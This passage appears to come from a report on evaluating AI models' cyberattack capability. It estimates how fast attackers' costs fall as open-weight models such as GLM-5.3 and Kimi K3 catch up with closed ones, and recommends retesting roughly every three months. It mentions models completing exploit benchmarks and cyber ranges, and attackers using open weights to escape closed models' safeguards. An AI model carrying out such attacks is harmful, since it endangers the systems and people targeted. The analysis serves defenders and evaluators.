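CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Knowing the lag in months helps defenders plan, but nobody can use it to estimate what an attacker would pay without knowing what the leading systems cost to use.

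### Why a cost bound expires

An upper limit on an attacker's cost, such as Leaf's $227, will still be true next year, but it may be too loose to be useful. A lower limit inferred from failures can become false, because the next model may succeed for less.

A developer can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. AISI's results for Mythos Preview rose with a newer checkpoint. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from later training. Z.ai says exploitation scores more than doubled. Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a similar result in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.2, so a test of the best open-weight model in June was badly out of date by September.

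Better harnesses and cheaper models also lower the cost. Running GPT-5.5 in Codex cut its cost per run on *ExploitBench* to a fifth. In July 2026, AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. However, V4-Pro did much worse than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, so the saving applies only to work that the cheaper model can do.

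Open-weight models then bring the ability to attackers who can't get past a closed model's safeguards. Estimates of how long this takes differ.

| Source | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on ranges |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The last figure comes from an index of cyber benchmarks described in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The current estimates may differ mainly because they come from different tests. AISI found a longer lag on attacks across a network than on short tasks, so defenders may have more time before open-weight models can carry out long chains reliably.

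An attacker may not need a model that succeeds reliably. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the range The Last Ones in one of ten runs. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and planned to publish its weights that month, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range.

### How often to repeat the test

The right interval depends on how fast the cost falls and how large an error the decision can tolerate. If the cost halves every h months, the estimate will be too high by a factor of F after:

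months = h × log₂(F)

Three comparisons give a rough idea of h.

| Comparison | Cost before and after | Time between | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per task | $15.17 → $6.12 | 4 months | 3.1 months |
| OpenAI's two Linux runs, per exploit | $3,090 → $1,279 | 3 months | 2.4 months |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, per task | $12.50 → $0.28 | 5 months | 0.9 months |

These are only three cases, and the two from AISI leave out the hardest tasks, where the cheaper model may fail. If costs halve every three months, an estimate will be twice the actual cost after three months and four times the actual cost after six. Leaf's $227 would drop below $150, the bottom of its range, in less than two months.

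The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones suggests a similar interval. If an open-weight model can match a closed one after four months, and testing and writing up take a month, the evaluator has to start retesting within three months to warn defenders in time. Three months is therefore a sensible default, but retesting can wait six months if only a fourfold drop in the attacker's cost would change the decision.

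Evaluators should retest early if there is a new version of the model, a new leading open-weight model or a much better harness. They don't need to rerun the test when token prices change, because they can recalculate the cost from the recorded tokens. The default retesting schedule also needs review, because estimates of how quickly models are improving can change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and AISI later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

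A repeat test should include some of the old flaws, so that the results are comparable, and some disclosed since the last test. If it includes only the old flaws, a newer model may appear to have improved just because those flaws, and exploits for them, have entered its training data.
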